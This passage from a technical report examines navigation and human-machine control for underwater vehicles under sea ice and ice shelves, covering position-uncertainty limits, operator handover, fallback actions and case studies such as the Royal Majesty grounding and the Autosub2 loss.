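A vehicle under drifting ice can measure its speed against either the seabed or the moving ice, and each causes trouble. If it uses the seabed, it can return quite accurately to the spot where it left the ship. But if the ice has carried the ship along at 0.1 metres per second in the meantime, the ship will be two kilometres from that spot by the time the vehicle returns.

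Using the ice as the reference largely removes this problem, because a ship that drifts with the pack stays in the same place relative to the ice. But the pack also rotates, and Bowen and colleagues point out that the vehicle cannot observe this rotation, which puts a systematic error into its dead reckoning. The gyroscopes measure direction relative to the Earth, and the DVL measures only how fast the ice overhead is passing. If the pack turns by 5 degrees before the vehicle starts back, the ship will be 1.7 kilometres from the point the vehicle is heading for. If the pack turns by the same amount steadily during the return, the distance is about half as large.

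Nothing on board looks wrong while this happens. *NAViLoss* reports that Snapir's fail-safe mechanism continuously monitors the quality of DVL data and whether the sonar still has a lock on the bottom. A similar monitor on an under-ice vehicle would detect a lost echo, but turning ice returns an excellent echo, so the monitor would find no fault.

The people on the ship can solve the problem easily because they have satellite positions and a compass, and a ship lodged in ice turns with the ice. If they send the ship's position, movement and heading in a short acoustic message, the vehicle can correct its target.

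### What each side should supply

The vehicle has to compute its own position continuously. Six sensors that each produce a 16-bit reading 100 times a second generate 9,600 bits a second, while the long-range acoustic modem carries at most 300. The ship therefore can't receive enough data to do the calculation, even if the operator does nothing else.

The operator can give the vehicle an outside fix, the ship's movement, and some judgement about the chart, none of which the vehicle's sensors can supply. A person may recognise that a stretch of seabed was charted from a handful of old soundings, or that the reported track runs over a ridge while the reported depths show a plain. The ship's computer can broadcast the ship's position and a ranging signal automatically, so some of this help can continue when the operator is not paying attention. Losing the link is much worse than losing the operator's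 attention, because both the advice and the fixes stop.

It makes sense to base permission to steer on how uncertain the vehicle's position is. Navigation software normally computes this uncertainty with a Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the new position and widens the margin of error around it. When a fix arrives, the filter weighs it against the prediction and narrows the margin. The vehicle might have permission to head for the ship only if the margin it predicts for its arrival, not just the margin at the start of the trip, is smaller than the range of the ship's beacons.

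If the two DVL errors in the table, 35 metres sideways and 100 metres along the track, are typical sizes, the region that contains the vehicle with 95 per cent probability would extend about 250 metres ahead of and behind its computed position. This is comfortably within the one-kilometre range of the beacons, so the vehicle may go. It should not be allowed to use a 300-metre-wide channel that lies across its route, because the region is longer than the channel is wide. A new fix halfway home could make the channel acceptable, and a DVL failure could be a reason to withdraw permission for the whole trip.

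The rule's weakness is that the filter computes the margin from the error engineers expect from each sensor, without measuring its own error. In the course text from the Air Force Academy, some of these expected values come from a test in which the INS sits still for about six hours. If the pack ice starts to turn and nobody has allowed for that, the margin stays as narrow as before. Map matching has a related problem. *Advances in Terrain Aided Navigation for Underwater Vehicles* notes that heavy computation often forces engineers to use simplified models, and that the mismatch with the real system sometimes makes the estimate overconfident.

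A standard precaution is to compare each new measurement with the filter's prediction and raise an alarm if they differ by more than the allowed margin. This works well when the measurement is independent of the prediction, but otherwise the vessel can head for a shoal for a day and a half without setting off the alarm.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. The following night it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs how a modern ship got so far off course in calm weather.

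About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite aerial came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning from the ship's gyrocompass and speed log, as designed, and kept sending positions to the autopilot, which followed them for the rest of the 34-hour voyage. Wind and sea from the east-north-east pushed the ship sideways at about half a nautical mile an hour, which the dead reckoning did not account for. An unaided INS with a gyroscope drift of 0.01 degrees an hour accumulates position error at a similar rate.

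The autopilot computed its own dead-reckoning position and was designed to sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read those marks, because they expected a failed GPS receiver to send empty fields or a frozen position.

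The crew had a fair chance of noticing the error. The GPS receiver chirped for one second, then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. Nobody had connected it to an external alarm. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot repeated the error. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the correct position where the ship grounded, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. Two officers said they had compared the two systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was doing so deliberately. The autopilot could not compare them.

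The officers also misread or failed to act on evidence from outside the bridge. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the time, distance and bearing he expected, and took it for the one that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, later explaining that the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the traffic lanes, and then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting for harbours.

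Engineers could reasonably conclude from this either that people should stay involved or that they should be relied on less. An alert person with a chart and a radar would have saved the ship, but there were people on the bridge the whole time, and they trusted the screen over what they could see of the sea. The NTSB recommended crew training, several independent position receivers, software to compare their readings, and alarms that continue until somebody acts. The autopilot's manual had already warned that a navigator might lose interest in watching a system that never failed, and suggested that the next step would be to automate the monitoring.

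For a submarine, the most useful lesson is that position sources should be independent. Two dead-reckoning calculations that share a compass count as one source, however closely they agree, because a compass fault affects both. The same fault can also lead the software to choose the wrong course. A range from the ship or a position matched to a seabed map would count as a second source.

Permission to steer should therefore have a second limit that does not depend on the filter's own estimate of its error. The simplest check is to multiply the distance travelled since the last independent fix by the worst error rate seen in trials. At 10 per cent, the upper figure from the November 2026 trials, a vehicle that has to arrive within one kilometre of its ship could travel 10 kilometres on dead reckoning alone. It would need at least one independent fix to make the 20-kilometre trip. A better-tested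 vehicle could be allowed a longer limit, but under drifting ice its distance from the ship would also have to count, because a small rotation of the ice moves a distant target more than a near one.

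## Dividing control between operator and machine

A limit on dead reckoning settles how far the software may take the vehicle by itself. While the link works, the operator and the software also need a rule about who steers. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at one metre per second under sea ice when its sonar detects a keel, a ridge of ice that hangs down into the water. The keel is 40 metres ahead and 20 metres wide. The two could deal with it in any of these ways:

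- Supervisory control: the operator orders the vehicle to a point beyond the keel and monitors its progress. The software picks a side and works the thrusters.
- Traded control: the operator steers by joystick until the keel appears, then passes control authority to the software, which takes the vehicle round. The operator takes authority back on the far side.
- Shared control: the operator keeps steering, the software steers at the same time, and the thrusters follow a mixture of the two.

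The choice matters most if the operator disengages partway through a manoeuvre. Under supervisory control, the vehicle already has a destination and can finish the manoeuvre. Under traded control, if the operator was steering, nobody steers until the vehicle's timer for missed heartbeats runs out. If that timer were set to three minutes, the vehicle would hit the ice long before it ran out, unless its software could take over as soon as it detected the keel.

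The literature uses "shared autonomy" more broadly than "shared control". The review *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) applies the term even to systems in which the operator only sets goals and supervises. *Shared Autonomy in Unprepared Environments*, from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, treats shared control as one form of shared autonomy. A vehicle with "shared autonomy" may therefore never combine steering commands from two sources.

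### Blending two steering commands

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average:

command = a × operator's input + (1 − a) × machine's input

The weight a ranges from 0, where the machine has full control, to 1, where the operator does. Engineers can fix the weight or let the software vary it, for instance by lowering it when the machine has a confident estimate of where the operator wants to go. Researchers often call this policy blending, after a paper by Dragan and Srinivasa. *TASC* (2025) and other recent work on robot arms still cite that paper.

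Blending works well when both want to pass the keel on the same side. If the operator steers 20 degrees left, the machine 30 degrees left and a is 0.5, the vehicle turns 25 degrees left and misses the ice. Now suppose the operator steers 30 degrees left and the machine 30 degrees right. Counting left as negative:

command = 0.5 × (−30°) + 0.5 × 30° = 0°

The vehicle goes straight into the keel. To miss it, a vehicle small enough to treat as a point must turn at least 14 degrees left or right. With the weight a at 0.7, it turns only 12 degrees left, and it hits the ice for any fixed weight between about 0.27 and 0.73. Either input alone would have been safe, but their average steers the vehicle into the ice between them. Software that recalculates on the way might change sides once the vehicle had drifted to the left, but an exactly even split produces no drift.

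One remedy is to choose which side to pass on first, normally the operator's choice, and only then blend the two headings. Another is to obey the operator without averaging, unless the ordered heading would hit something, in which case the software substitutes the nearest safe heading. If the operator steered 10 degrees left, the vehicle would steer a little over 14. The software would still need a rule for when the operator steers at the exact middle of the keel.

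A different failure occurs when the operator disengages. The released joystick springs back to the centre, and the formula treats this as a command to go straight ahead. If the software's safe route requires a 30-degree right turn and a is 0.7, the vehicle turns only 9 degrees and hits the keel. The software therefore has to distinguish an operator who is holding the stick at the centre from one who has let go. In the second case it must give its own steering full weight, which is a handover of control even if nobody pressed a button.

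Blending also needs fresh input, which sound cannot deliver over 20 kilometres, so shared control belongs on a fibre or at short range.

### Why Nereid Under Ice keeps a person in charge

Nereid Under Ice, the hybrid vehicle tethered by a hair-thin fibre, mostly uses traded and supervisory control. The pilot steers it like an ordinary ROV from the moment it enters the water. Bowen and colleagues left out descent weights so that the pilot would have control throughout the launch. At the end of a normal dive, the pilot brings the vehicle up into a pool of open water beside the ship and switches to a radio link, and the crew then cut the fibre.

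If the fibre breaks earlier, operators direct the vehicle back by acoustic command. With few exceptions, it travels by itself only if the acoustic link fails too. Bowen and colleagues do not argue for this order at length, but their account of the ice largely explains it.

Under sea ice, a vehicle that has not failed catastrophically can drop ballast, rest against the underside of the ice and wait for rescue. Moving is riskier, because the ice drifts and rotates, and the vehicle's estimate of the ship's position becomes less accurate over time. A wrong turn also uses charge. The preliminary range was 40 kilometres, not counting a reserve, which is just enough to travel 20 kilometres out and back.

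Meanwhile, the people on the ship may be able to restore contact by raising or lowering their acoustic modem, which hangs in its own cage, to find a better path for the sound. A vehicle that set off as soon as the fibre broke would lose this help, when waiting a few minutes might be enough.

A ship cannot break ice as thick as a glacier or ice shelf, and a vehicle waiting beneath it might wait for ever, so Bowen and colleagues require the vehicle to be able to return by itself from its maximum distance. They plan to use the same equipment there as under sea ice, but different software rules. Even under sea ice, the vehicle's response depends on how well it is navigating and how far away the ship is. The order of control for sea ice is therefore a judgement about those surroundings, and a designer who copied it for a vehicle under an ice shelf could lose the vehicle.

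### The 2014 Arctic dives

The team first took the vehicle under ice in July 2014, from the German icebreaker *Polarstern* at 86 degrees north. *Preliminary Polar Sea Trials of Nereid-UI* (2014), the team's summary, describes four dives. The vehicle went up to 800 metres from the ship and 45 metres deep, and travelled as much as 3.7 kilometres under moving ice. The fibre lasted for most of every dive but failed in three of the four. Each time, operators brought the vehicle back to the ship by acoustically commanding a series of short manoeuvres.

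*Trial By Ice*, a magazine article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives a more exciting version of one return. The pilot had turned for home when a current pushed the fibre into the vehicle's path, and the vehicle ran over it and cut it. According to the article, this ended all communication with the ship and field-tested the vehicle's "homing ability", which worked perfectly.

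The two accounts may describe the same event at different levels of detail, since the vehicle's software held heading, depth and position during each manoeuvre. But the team's summary says that people commanded the return in all three cases, and it is the better evidence because it comes from the people who did it. The article is also imprecise about the communications link. It says the team guided a cut-off vehicle from under the ice by radio, but the radio that Bowen and colleagues fitted works only on deck or at the surface. Woods Hole's fact sheet *Nereid Under Ice* simplifies in a similar way, saying that the vehicle will return by itself if the tether breaks.

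The dives are therefore good evidence that operators can bring a vehicle home by sound, but they are not evidence that it can find its own way. They also took place at short range. At 800 metres, a command arrives in about half a second. If operators used the same method from 20 kilometres, with 30-second manoeuvres and a stop for a reply after each one, the vehicle would need about 670 commands. The wait for each reply would shrink from 27 seconds to almost nothing as the vehicle approached the ship, but the waits would add about two and a half hours in total to a trip of five and a half hours. Operators at that distance would have to order longer legs and leave more of the steering to the software. Bowen and colleagues accept that a return from the full distance must be at least partly autonomous.

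Four dives are too few to give a reliable failure rate (with three failures, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 per cent). But the failures do suggest that designers should treat a broken fibre as an ordinary event, with a procedure the crew have practised.

### Sharing the work over a poor link

Researchers later used the same vehicle, Nereid Under Ice, to test how much an operator can do with very little data. *Enhancing scientific exploration of the deep sea through shared autonomy in remote manipulation* (Phung, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which took place in the San Pedro Basin off California. Team members in Chicago, Boston and Woods Hole used SHARC (SHared Autonomy for Remote Collaboration), which lets people direct a robot arm from far away, to take a sediment sample and X-ray measurements of microbes more than 1,000 metres down.

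The operator chooses a target, and the software plans how to move the arm there without hitting anything. Before the arm moves, the operator sees the planned motion in a three-dimensional model of the worksite. This report calls this supervisory control because the system does not blend the operator's hand movements with the machine's.

The team's laboratory study, *A Shared Autonomy System for Precise and Efficient Remote Underwater Manipulation*, compared SHARC with the standard controller. Its 23 participants were six experienced ROV pilots and 17 novices. Five of the pilots used both systems, and each novice used one. Working from a separate room, participants operated the same type of arm as the vehicle's, in air. One task was to put a wooden block in a basket, and the other was to push a sampling tube into a printed target and return it to its holder. The researchers cut the operator's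 image feed from ten pictures a second to one every ten seconds.

Expected time is the average time for a task divided by the share of attempts that succeed, so a task that takes 200 seconds and works half the time has an expected time of 400 seconds. At ten pictures a second, SHARC and the standard controller had no statistically significant difference in expected time. At one picture every ten seconds, SHARC halved the pilots' expected time and made the novices 7.6 times faster. It also raised the success rate by 57 per cent for pilots and 278 per cent for novices. Nine of the 14 people who used the standard controller crashed the arm at least once, compared with one of the 14 who used SHARC.

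The picture rate fell with each block trial, then returned to ten a second in the last one. Because the trials with the lowest rates came late, practice should have helped people in them, but people using the standard controller slowed down. In the last trial, the pilots' expected time was 73 seconds with the standard controller and 107 seconds with SHARC, so an expert with a good link may still do best by hand.

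The results for the sampling tube are less one-sided:

| Participants and controller | Distance from target (accuracy) | Spread of attempts (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots, standard | 2.3 cm | 7.0 cm |
| Pilots, SHARC | 1.7 cm | 4.9 cm |
| Novices, standard | 2.5 cm | 6.8 cm |
| Novices, SHARC | 2.8 cm | 3.3 cm |

SHARC made the novices much more consistent but slightly less accurate. Its three-dimensional model was off by up to three centimetres. All five pilots checked the model against the camera pictures, but only two of the nine novices did, although they had the pictures too. People who supervise through a machine's model of the scene inherit its errors unless they check it against another source.

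These experiments are not evidence about emergency navigation. The arm stood on a fixed base, so no current could carry it away while the operator was thinking. An attentive person approved every plan, and an evaluator stopped any trial that became unsafe. The link was slow but never failed. Phung and colleagues also assume that the scene changes slowly compared with the delay, and they suggest adding software that replans without human help before anyone uses SHARC over an acoustic link. They estimate a delay of up to a minute with an acoustic modem at 5.3 kilobits per second. One of their 265-kilobit updates would take about 15 minutes over Nereid Under Ice's modem, which sends 300 bits per second. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of US defence research programmes, describes adapting SHARC to clear munitions in the surf, where the surroundings move quickly, but that is still a manipulation task.

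The preview is worth using for navigation too, because a route needs far less data than a picture. A route of ten waypoints, each with two 16-bit coordinates, takes 320 bits. The vehicle could send its intended route to the operator in about a second at 300 bits per second, or 16 seconds at 20 bits per second, and the operator could object before the vehicle set off.

### Giving orders in ordinary language

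Researchers have recently tried to replace the joystick with spoken or written instructions. SHARC already does this in a limited way. If an operator says "pick up the push core on the left", the software converts the words into one of its existing commands and handles it just as it would a mouse click. A misunderstanding should show up in the preview.

Grimaldi and colleagues' system gives more authority to a language model, which selects behaviours for two simulated AUVs. The model refreshes its information every second and can interrupt the current behaviour for one it rates as more urgent. When one vehicle finds an object it does not recognise, it can request identification from either a person or the other vehicle. The operator and the vehicles can both edit the stored description of the world that the model relies on. This is useful when the operator has new information, but a vehicle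 at sea would need a rule for resolving contradictions between their entries. Without one, the operator could lose influence over the route while still holding control authority.

In 2026 such systems were still some way from routine use. Abdullah and colleagues estimate that people remotely operate the vehicle in over 75 per cent of subsea deployments. They class supervisory control as selectively deployed, and language-based missions and learned autonomy as research. They think language interfaces still lack reliable interpretation, error handling and safe allocation of authority. A joystick requires the operator's constant attention, but the vehicle is unlikely to misinterpret its commands. The instruction "Come back the way you went" could mean the same track over the seabed or the same track under the ice, which may have moved two kilometres by then. The operator should see the route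 the software has planned from such an instruction before the vehicle follows it.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) reports that the steering worked throughout, but the helmsman's station no longer controlled it, and the crew thought they had lost steering.

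The crew had wanted to move only the throttles to a neighbouring console, the lee helm. At 05:20:39, according to the report as quoted in Professional Mariner, control of the steering moved there too. The rudders swung from 3 degrees starboard to zero, the ship began turning to port, and the helmsman reported a loss of steering. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm pulled back the port throttle. The Naval Safety Command explains that the two throttles were not coupled, so the starboard propeller kept turning fast and tightened the turn. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, sailors in a third position, at the stern, took over the steering. They also steered briefly but significantly to port, which the NTSB counts among the causes of the destroyer's movement into the tanker's path.

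The steering was in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of control. Someone at the lee helm had probably taken control without any action by the helmsman. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reproduces the NTSB's finding that pressing the emergency override button, which nobody did, would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The Navy's inquiry, which gCaptain published, found that nobody on the bridge was properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to weak training and procedures, and that the steering mode was a contributing factor.

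The crew mistook a transfer of control for a mechanical failure, and the transfer also cancelled the small rudder angle that had been keeping the ship straight. Better training might well have prevented the accident, so the console was not the only cause. But the same confusion can arise between an operator and an onboard program, and the operator has less chance of resolving it by looking across the room. Whichever takes over should start from the settings already in force and change them only by a deliberate command.

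### Handover in both directions

The collision shows the danger of letting one station take control by accident. Somebody must still be able to take control without asking permission, as the unused override button shows. In an ordinary handover, the side giving up control should keep steering until the other side confirms that it is ready.

When an operator hands control to the software, the request should include the task and its limits. The software checks its position uncertainty, charge and route, then either accepts and reports its plan or rejects the request and reports why. To hand control back, the software requests an operator, reports the reason, and states how long it can safely continue. It must keep control until someone answers, because the operator may not be at the controls. Having the operator repeat the vehicle's current heading or task would test attention better than having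 them press a button. If nobody answers in time, the vehicle must choose a fallback action.

The software should not be able to stop an operator from taking control in an emergency, but the takeover should require a distinct action that nobody could perform by accident while adjusting something else. Who takes over also matters. In SHARC, only authenticated team members can receive control, and only one "science operator" holds it at a time, which prevents conflicting orders.

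To prevent confusion, Abdullah and colleagues want the display to show, at every change of control, what triggered it, who now has authority, and how to override or recover. Under water, the display should also show how old that information is. "Software steering, reported 40 seconds ago" is more accurate than a green light, because control may have changed since the report.

Sending more messages cannot remove this uncertainty, because whoever sends the last one does not know whether it arrived. A reply would leave its own sender equally unsure. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. The practical answer is to keep the authoritative record of who has control on the vehicle, where the thrusters are, and to show a time-stamped copy on the ship's display.

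A command can also be in transit when control passes from the operator to the software. Suppose an operator 20 kilometres away orders the vehicle to turn 30 degrees left. Five seconds later, the vehicle's silence timer runs out, and the software takes over and turns toward the ship. The operator's order arrives about eight seconds after that. The turn would have taken the vehicle round the keel on its old heading, but now it might send the vehicle into the keel.

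Three precautions deal with most such cases. Orders should give an absolute heading, such as 210 degrees, so that their meaning does not depend on which way the vehicle is pointing. Each order should have its own number, so that the vehicle does not turn twice if the operator repeats an order that seemed lost. Each should also have an expiry time and a second number that goes up by one at every handover. If the software took control at handover 8, an ordinary order marked 7 is out of date, and the vehicle should not execute it. Its arrival may mean the link is working again, however, so the vehicle should reply with its current course and an invitation to take over.

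As an exception, the vehicle should obey any unexpired order to stop, whatever the order's handover number, because the operator may have seen a danger that the software has missed.

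## Fallback actions when the vehicle is alone

A vehicle that has requested an operator and received no answer can hold its position, surface, settle on the seabed or against the ice, return to where it started, continue its mission, or replan by choosing a new route or destination. Whether an action is safe depends mostly on where the vehicle is. No single action suits the open ocean, the water under an Antarctic ice shelf and a busy shipping lane.

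An ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, is typically 180 metres thick at its seaward end (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007, *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*), so no icebreaker can reach a stranded vehicle.

### Hold, surface or settle

Holding position gives the link time to come back, but few long-range AUVs can hover. Autosub2, a British research AUV, was slightly buoyant, so it floated upwards unless it was moving. A vehicle like that has to circle to hold its position.

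In 1999 its predecessor, Autosub1, did this by accident. Seven hours into a mission in the North Sea, a software bug made it repeatedly circle an oval of 125 by 75 metres, at its correct depth. The people on the ship found it easily by listening for its acoustic pinger. Griffiths and Trembanis report one expert's estimates of the chance that the same bug would cause the loss of a vehicle elsewhere: 0.1 per cent in open water, 0.3 per cent near the coast, 10 per cent under sea ice and 70 per cent under an ice shelf. The expert thought that a vehicle circling under an ice shelf would certainly be lost, and put the chance below 100 per cent only because a short mission might end before the bug appeared.

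Slow vehicles can hold position for much longer. In the Beaufort Sea in 2019 and 2020, a glider spent 233 consecutive days under sea ice, diving once a day without human direction. The gliders there were programmed to stay near a fixed point and mostly kept within 20 kilometres of it. That is close enough for measuring the ocean, but a vehicle holding position this loosely in a shipping lane could drift across the traffic.

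In deep enough water, a vehicle is fairly safe in a shipping lane if it stays well below the deepest hulls. The coastal setting that Griffiths and Trembanis describe is at most 40 metres deep and has tidal currents of 1 to 1.5 metres per second. Autosub2 travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second, so it would have needed most of its speed just to stay in place.

In the open ocean, surfacing is usually the best choice because the vehicle can get a satellite fix and call for help. Surfacing can still fail, however. Stanway describes how the team operating the research vehicle ABE checked its independent emergency systems before a dive, then lost contact with all of them at once. The team suspected that a single catastrophic failure had disabled everything.

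Surfacing pins the vehicle against the ice if it is under an ice shelf, and can put it in front of a ship if it is in a shipping lane. A vehicle rising at half a metre per second from 100 metres down takes 200 seconds to surface. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in that time, and its crew would not see the vehicle until the end of its ascent.

Settling on the bottom saves charge and stops the vehicle drifting, but only if the hull can withstand the pressure. The British vehicle Autosub3 can dive to 1,600 metres (Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues, 2012, *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity*), and the Australian vehicle nupiri muka can reach 5,000 metres (King, 2021, *Robotic exploration beneath the ice*). Nupiri muka could therefore wait for help on a seabed 4,000 metres down, but Autosub3 would implode before reaching it.

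Autosub3 once spent several weeks on the floor of the Celtic Sea. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* explains that a faulty navigation sensor sent it the wrong way, and that it hit the seabed and became tangled in a discarded fishing net. The ship's crew estimated its position from its emergency beacon but were short of time, so another ship collected it later. Although it ended up there by accident, the seabed turned out to be a reasonable place to wait. In a shipping lane, a vehicle on the bottom is clear of ships' hulls, but anchors and trawls can still hit it.

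Griffiths and Trembanis think a remotely operated vehicle might reach an AUV stranded under an ice shelf within a few hundred metres of the edge. Further in, a rescue team would have to know the AUV's position accurately and drill down with hot water, which is very expensive. Settling against the ice is therefore much worse under an ice shelf than under sea ice, where Nereid Under Ice could wait for an icebreaker.

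### Return, continue or replan

A vehicle under an ice shelf has to reach open water before anyone can recover it, so returning is usually its best choice. But a return can go wrong even with a ship nearby. Autosub3 had a homing mode in which it steered towards a sound signal from its ship. A fault list published by Griffiths and Trembanis describes a trial in which homing failed and the vehicle headed off in an uncontrolled direction until the team stopped it by acoustic command. In another, it switched to homing just before it was due to dive and headed north. The team caught up only because their acoustic equipment happened to be set up so that the ship could travel at 9 knots instead of 6. They had expected the vehicle to leave homing mode after two minutes, but found that it would keep to its last heading indefinitely. A return routine therefore needs its own limit and a second action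 for when it fails.

Continuing the mission is often sensible, because many missions include long periods without contact. Continuing becomes much riskier if the vehicle develops a fault. For example, an AUV might lose one of its two batteries 20 kilometres into a mission that goes 60 kilometres into the cavity under an ice shelf and back. It would then have 20 kilometres left to travel if it turned round, but 100 if it continued.

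A decision to continue can also harm other people. In April 2015 a submerged Royal Navy submarine with a crew aboard caught the fishing gear of the trawler *Karen* east of Ardglass in Northern Ireland. It towed the trawler backwards and partly under water before the cables gave way, according to *Collision between the stern trawler Karen and a dived Royal Navy submarine* (2016), a report by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). A small AUV could hardly drag a trawler under, but some of the uncrewed submarines that navies are now ordering are much larger.

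Replanning gives the software the most freedom. In a shipping lane, it could be the best option, because the vehicle could travel to quieter water before surfacing. Under an ice shelf, a new route could lead the vehicle into unmapped ice or seabed. Marine Technology Magazine (2020) describes AUVs that select an abort route from parameters set in advance, and notes that under unknown ice the safest route may be the way the vehicle came, even if others are shorter. The vehicle has at least already passed through the gaps on that route.

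| Action | Open ocean | Under an ice shelf | Shipping lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Safe while the charge lasts | Useful only if the link may return | Possible in deep water with weak currents |
| Surface | Usually best | Traps the vehicle against the ice | Risks a collision |
| Settle | Crushes many vehicles | Makes rescue almost impossible | Avoids hulls, but not anchors and trawls |
| Return | Works if the ship is still there | Usually best | Safe until the vehicle has to surface |
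| Continue | Fine if the silence is expected | Fine only for a healthy vehicle | Endangers other vessels and their gear |
| Replan | Useful if the ship has moved | Dangerous without a map | Best if it leads to quiet water |

Returning has the fewest bad entries, but a vehicle with a navigation fault cannot rely on it anywhere. Surfacing is usually the best choice in the open ocean but close to the worst under an ice shelf, so a vehicle that travels between the two on one mission cannot use the same emergency routine throughout.

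### The loss of Autosub2

Autosub2 failed to return on 16 February 2005 from its second mission under Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf. After a critical failure or a loss of power, the vehicle released an emergency beacon on a 15-metre cable, and the beacon chirped once a minute so that a ship could locate it. The beacon was still working, but Autosub2 lay under 250 metres of ice, some 15 kilometres from the edge, according to Griffiths and Trembanis. The National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action* recounts that the team knew exactly where the vehicle was but had no chance of recovering it.

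The board of inquiry concluded that Autosub2 was lost because of a technical failure on the vehicle. Nobody could examine the vehicle, so the board estimated how likely different failures were. It rated an abort command and a loss of power equally likely, according to *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006). The actual cause remains unknown.

An abort on an Autosub typically drops a weight, which would have pressed the vehicle against the underside of the ice shelf. A loss of power would probably have had the same result, because the vehicle floats up when its propeller stops. The beacon would have deployed in both cases, so the board could not tell from its signal which had happened.

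The board also estimated where the fault had originated:

| Origin of the fault | Estimated likelihood |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operation | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These percentages are judgements that a group of experts agreed on, and Griffiths and Trembanis point out that estimates reached this way are vulnerable to group-think. The board's practical advice does not depend on the exact figures. The board recommended particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring harnesses because the vehicle had so many. It accepted that the engineering was sound, but considered the lack of any formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk a major management weakness.

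Autosub3's early record shows why an unwanted abort was a realistic possibility. The fault list for its trials and science missions in open and coastal water between July 2005 and July 2006 includes four aborts. One occurred when the vehicle went too deep because nobody had commanded a depth mode. The other three followed failures in the internal network that connects the vehicle's computers and sensors. The team traced one of these to badly crimped wiring joints, the sort of fault the board had warned about. In another, the abort release had been unable to communicate with the depth control unit for 403 seconds.

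The release apparently worked much like a heartbeat timer, except that one part of the vehicle monitored another. It had the same weakness, since it could not distinguish a failed depth controller from a working one with a bad connection. In open water, a false alarm does little more than end the mission early. Under an ice shelf, it could lead to the loss of the vehicle, so the software there should first try to restart the network or switch to a spare depth sensor, and release the weight only if nothing else can work.

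### Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier

In January 2009 the British team took Autosub3 to Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica, which ends in a floating ice shelf. According to the 2007 paper, only two AUVs had previously attempted missions under an ice shelf, and both had been casualties. Autosub3 completed six missions and covered 510 kilometres under the ice in 94 hours.

The team planned each mission so that an abort was possible where it could help. According to Jenkins and colleagues, the vehicle spent its first five hours in open water, where people on the ship could monitor it and send an abort signal if they detected a problem. At the vehicle's average speed under the ice, five hours is about 27 kilometres. As part of their risk estimate in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis (2008) had calculated that the team should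 monitor the vehicle for 28 to 48 kilometres, depending on the mission plan, before committing it to the ice.

The ship lost all contact once the vehicle was more than five kilometres under the ice. The ship then left to do other work and came back to the meeting point at the programmed time. If the vehicle had turned back early, it would have needed enough charge to wait there, perhaps for many hours. Such a plan has to define "return" by a place and a time, because the ship may be elsewhere when the vehicle turns back.

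The vehicle also needed a response to ice in its path. On earlier polar missions, Autosub2's avoidance software worked as follows:

1. It reacted if the forward-looking sonar detected something less than 100 metres away and getting closer, or if the vehicle had less than 50 metres of water to operate in.
2. The vehicle went back one kilometre along the course it had just travelled.
3. It tried again up to 500 metres to one side of its planned track, with larger safety margins above and below.
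4. If it met another obstacle, it went back again and chose a new sideways distance at random.
5. Once it was clear, it resumed its original course and margins.

Off north-east Greenland in 2004, the vehicle needed three attempts to get past the keel of an iceberg. Each retreat and return added about two kilometres, or 20 minutes at 1.7 metres per second. The method is crude, but it needs no map because the vehicle retreats through water it has just crossed. The random sideways distance keeps it from endlessly repeating the same failed attempt. This is a limited form of replanning, since the software changes the route by up to 500 metres but does not change the destination.

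Autosub3 hit the ice once, on its fourth mission, when it collided with the underside of the shelf inside a large crevasse about 55 kilometres from open water. Jenkins and colleagues report that it got itself out with minor damage and that the team repaired it and sent it on two more missions. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009) call the incident a "close scrape" in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*.

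Autosub returned after the collision because it kept moving. An abort in the crevasse would have driven it further up into the ice. Steve McPhail, who led the Autosub team, said in The Engineer's *Robo-sub surveys glacier* that every system had to work perfectly under the ice or the vehicle would be lost. The vehicle's return suggests that this was a little too pessimistic, because something had clearly gone wrong.

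### Ran and Ran II

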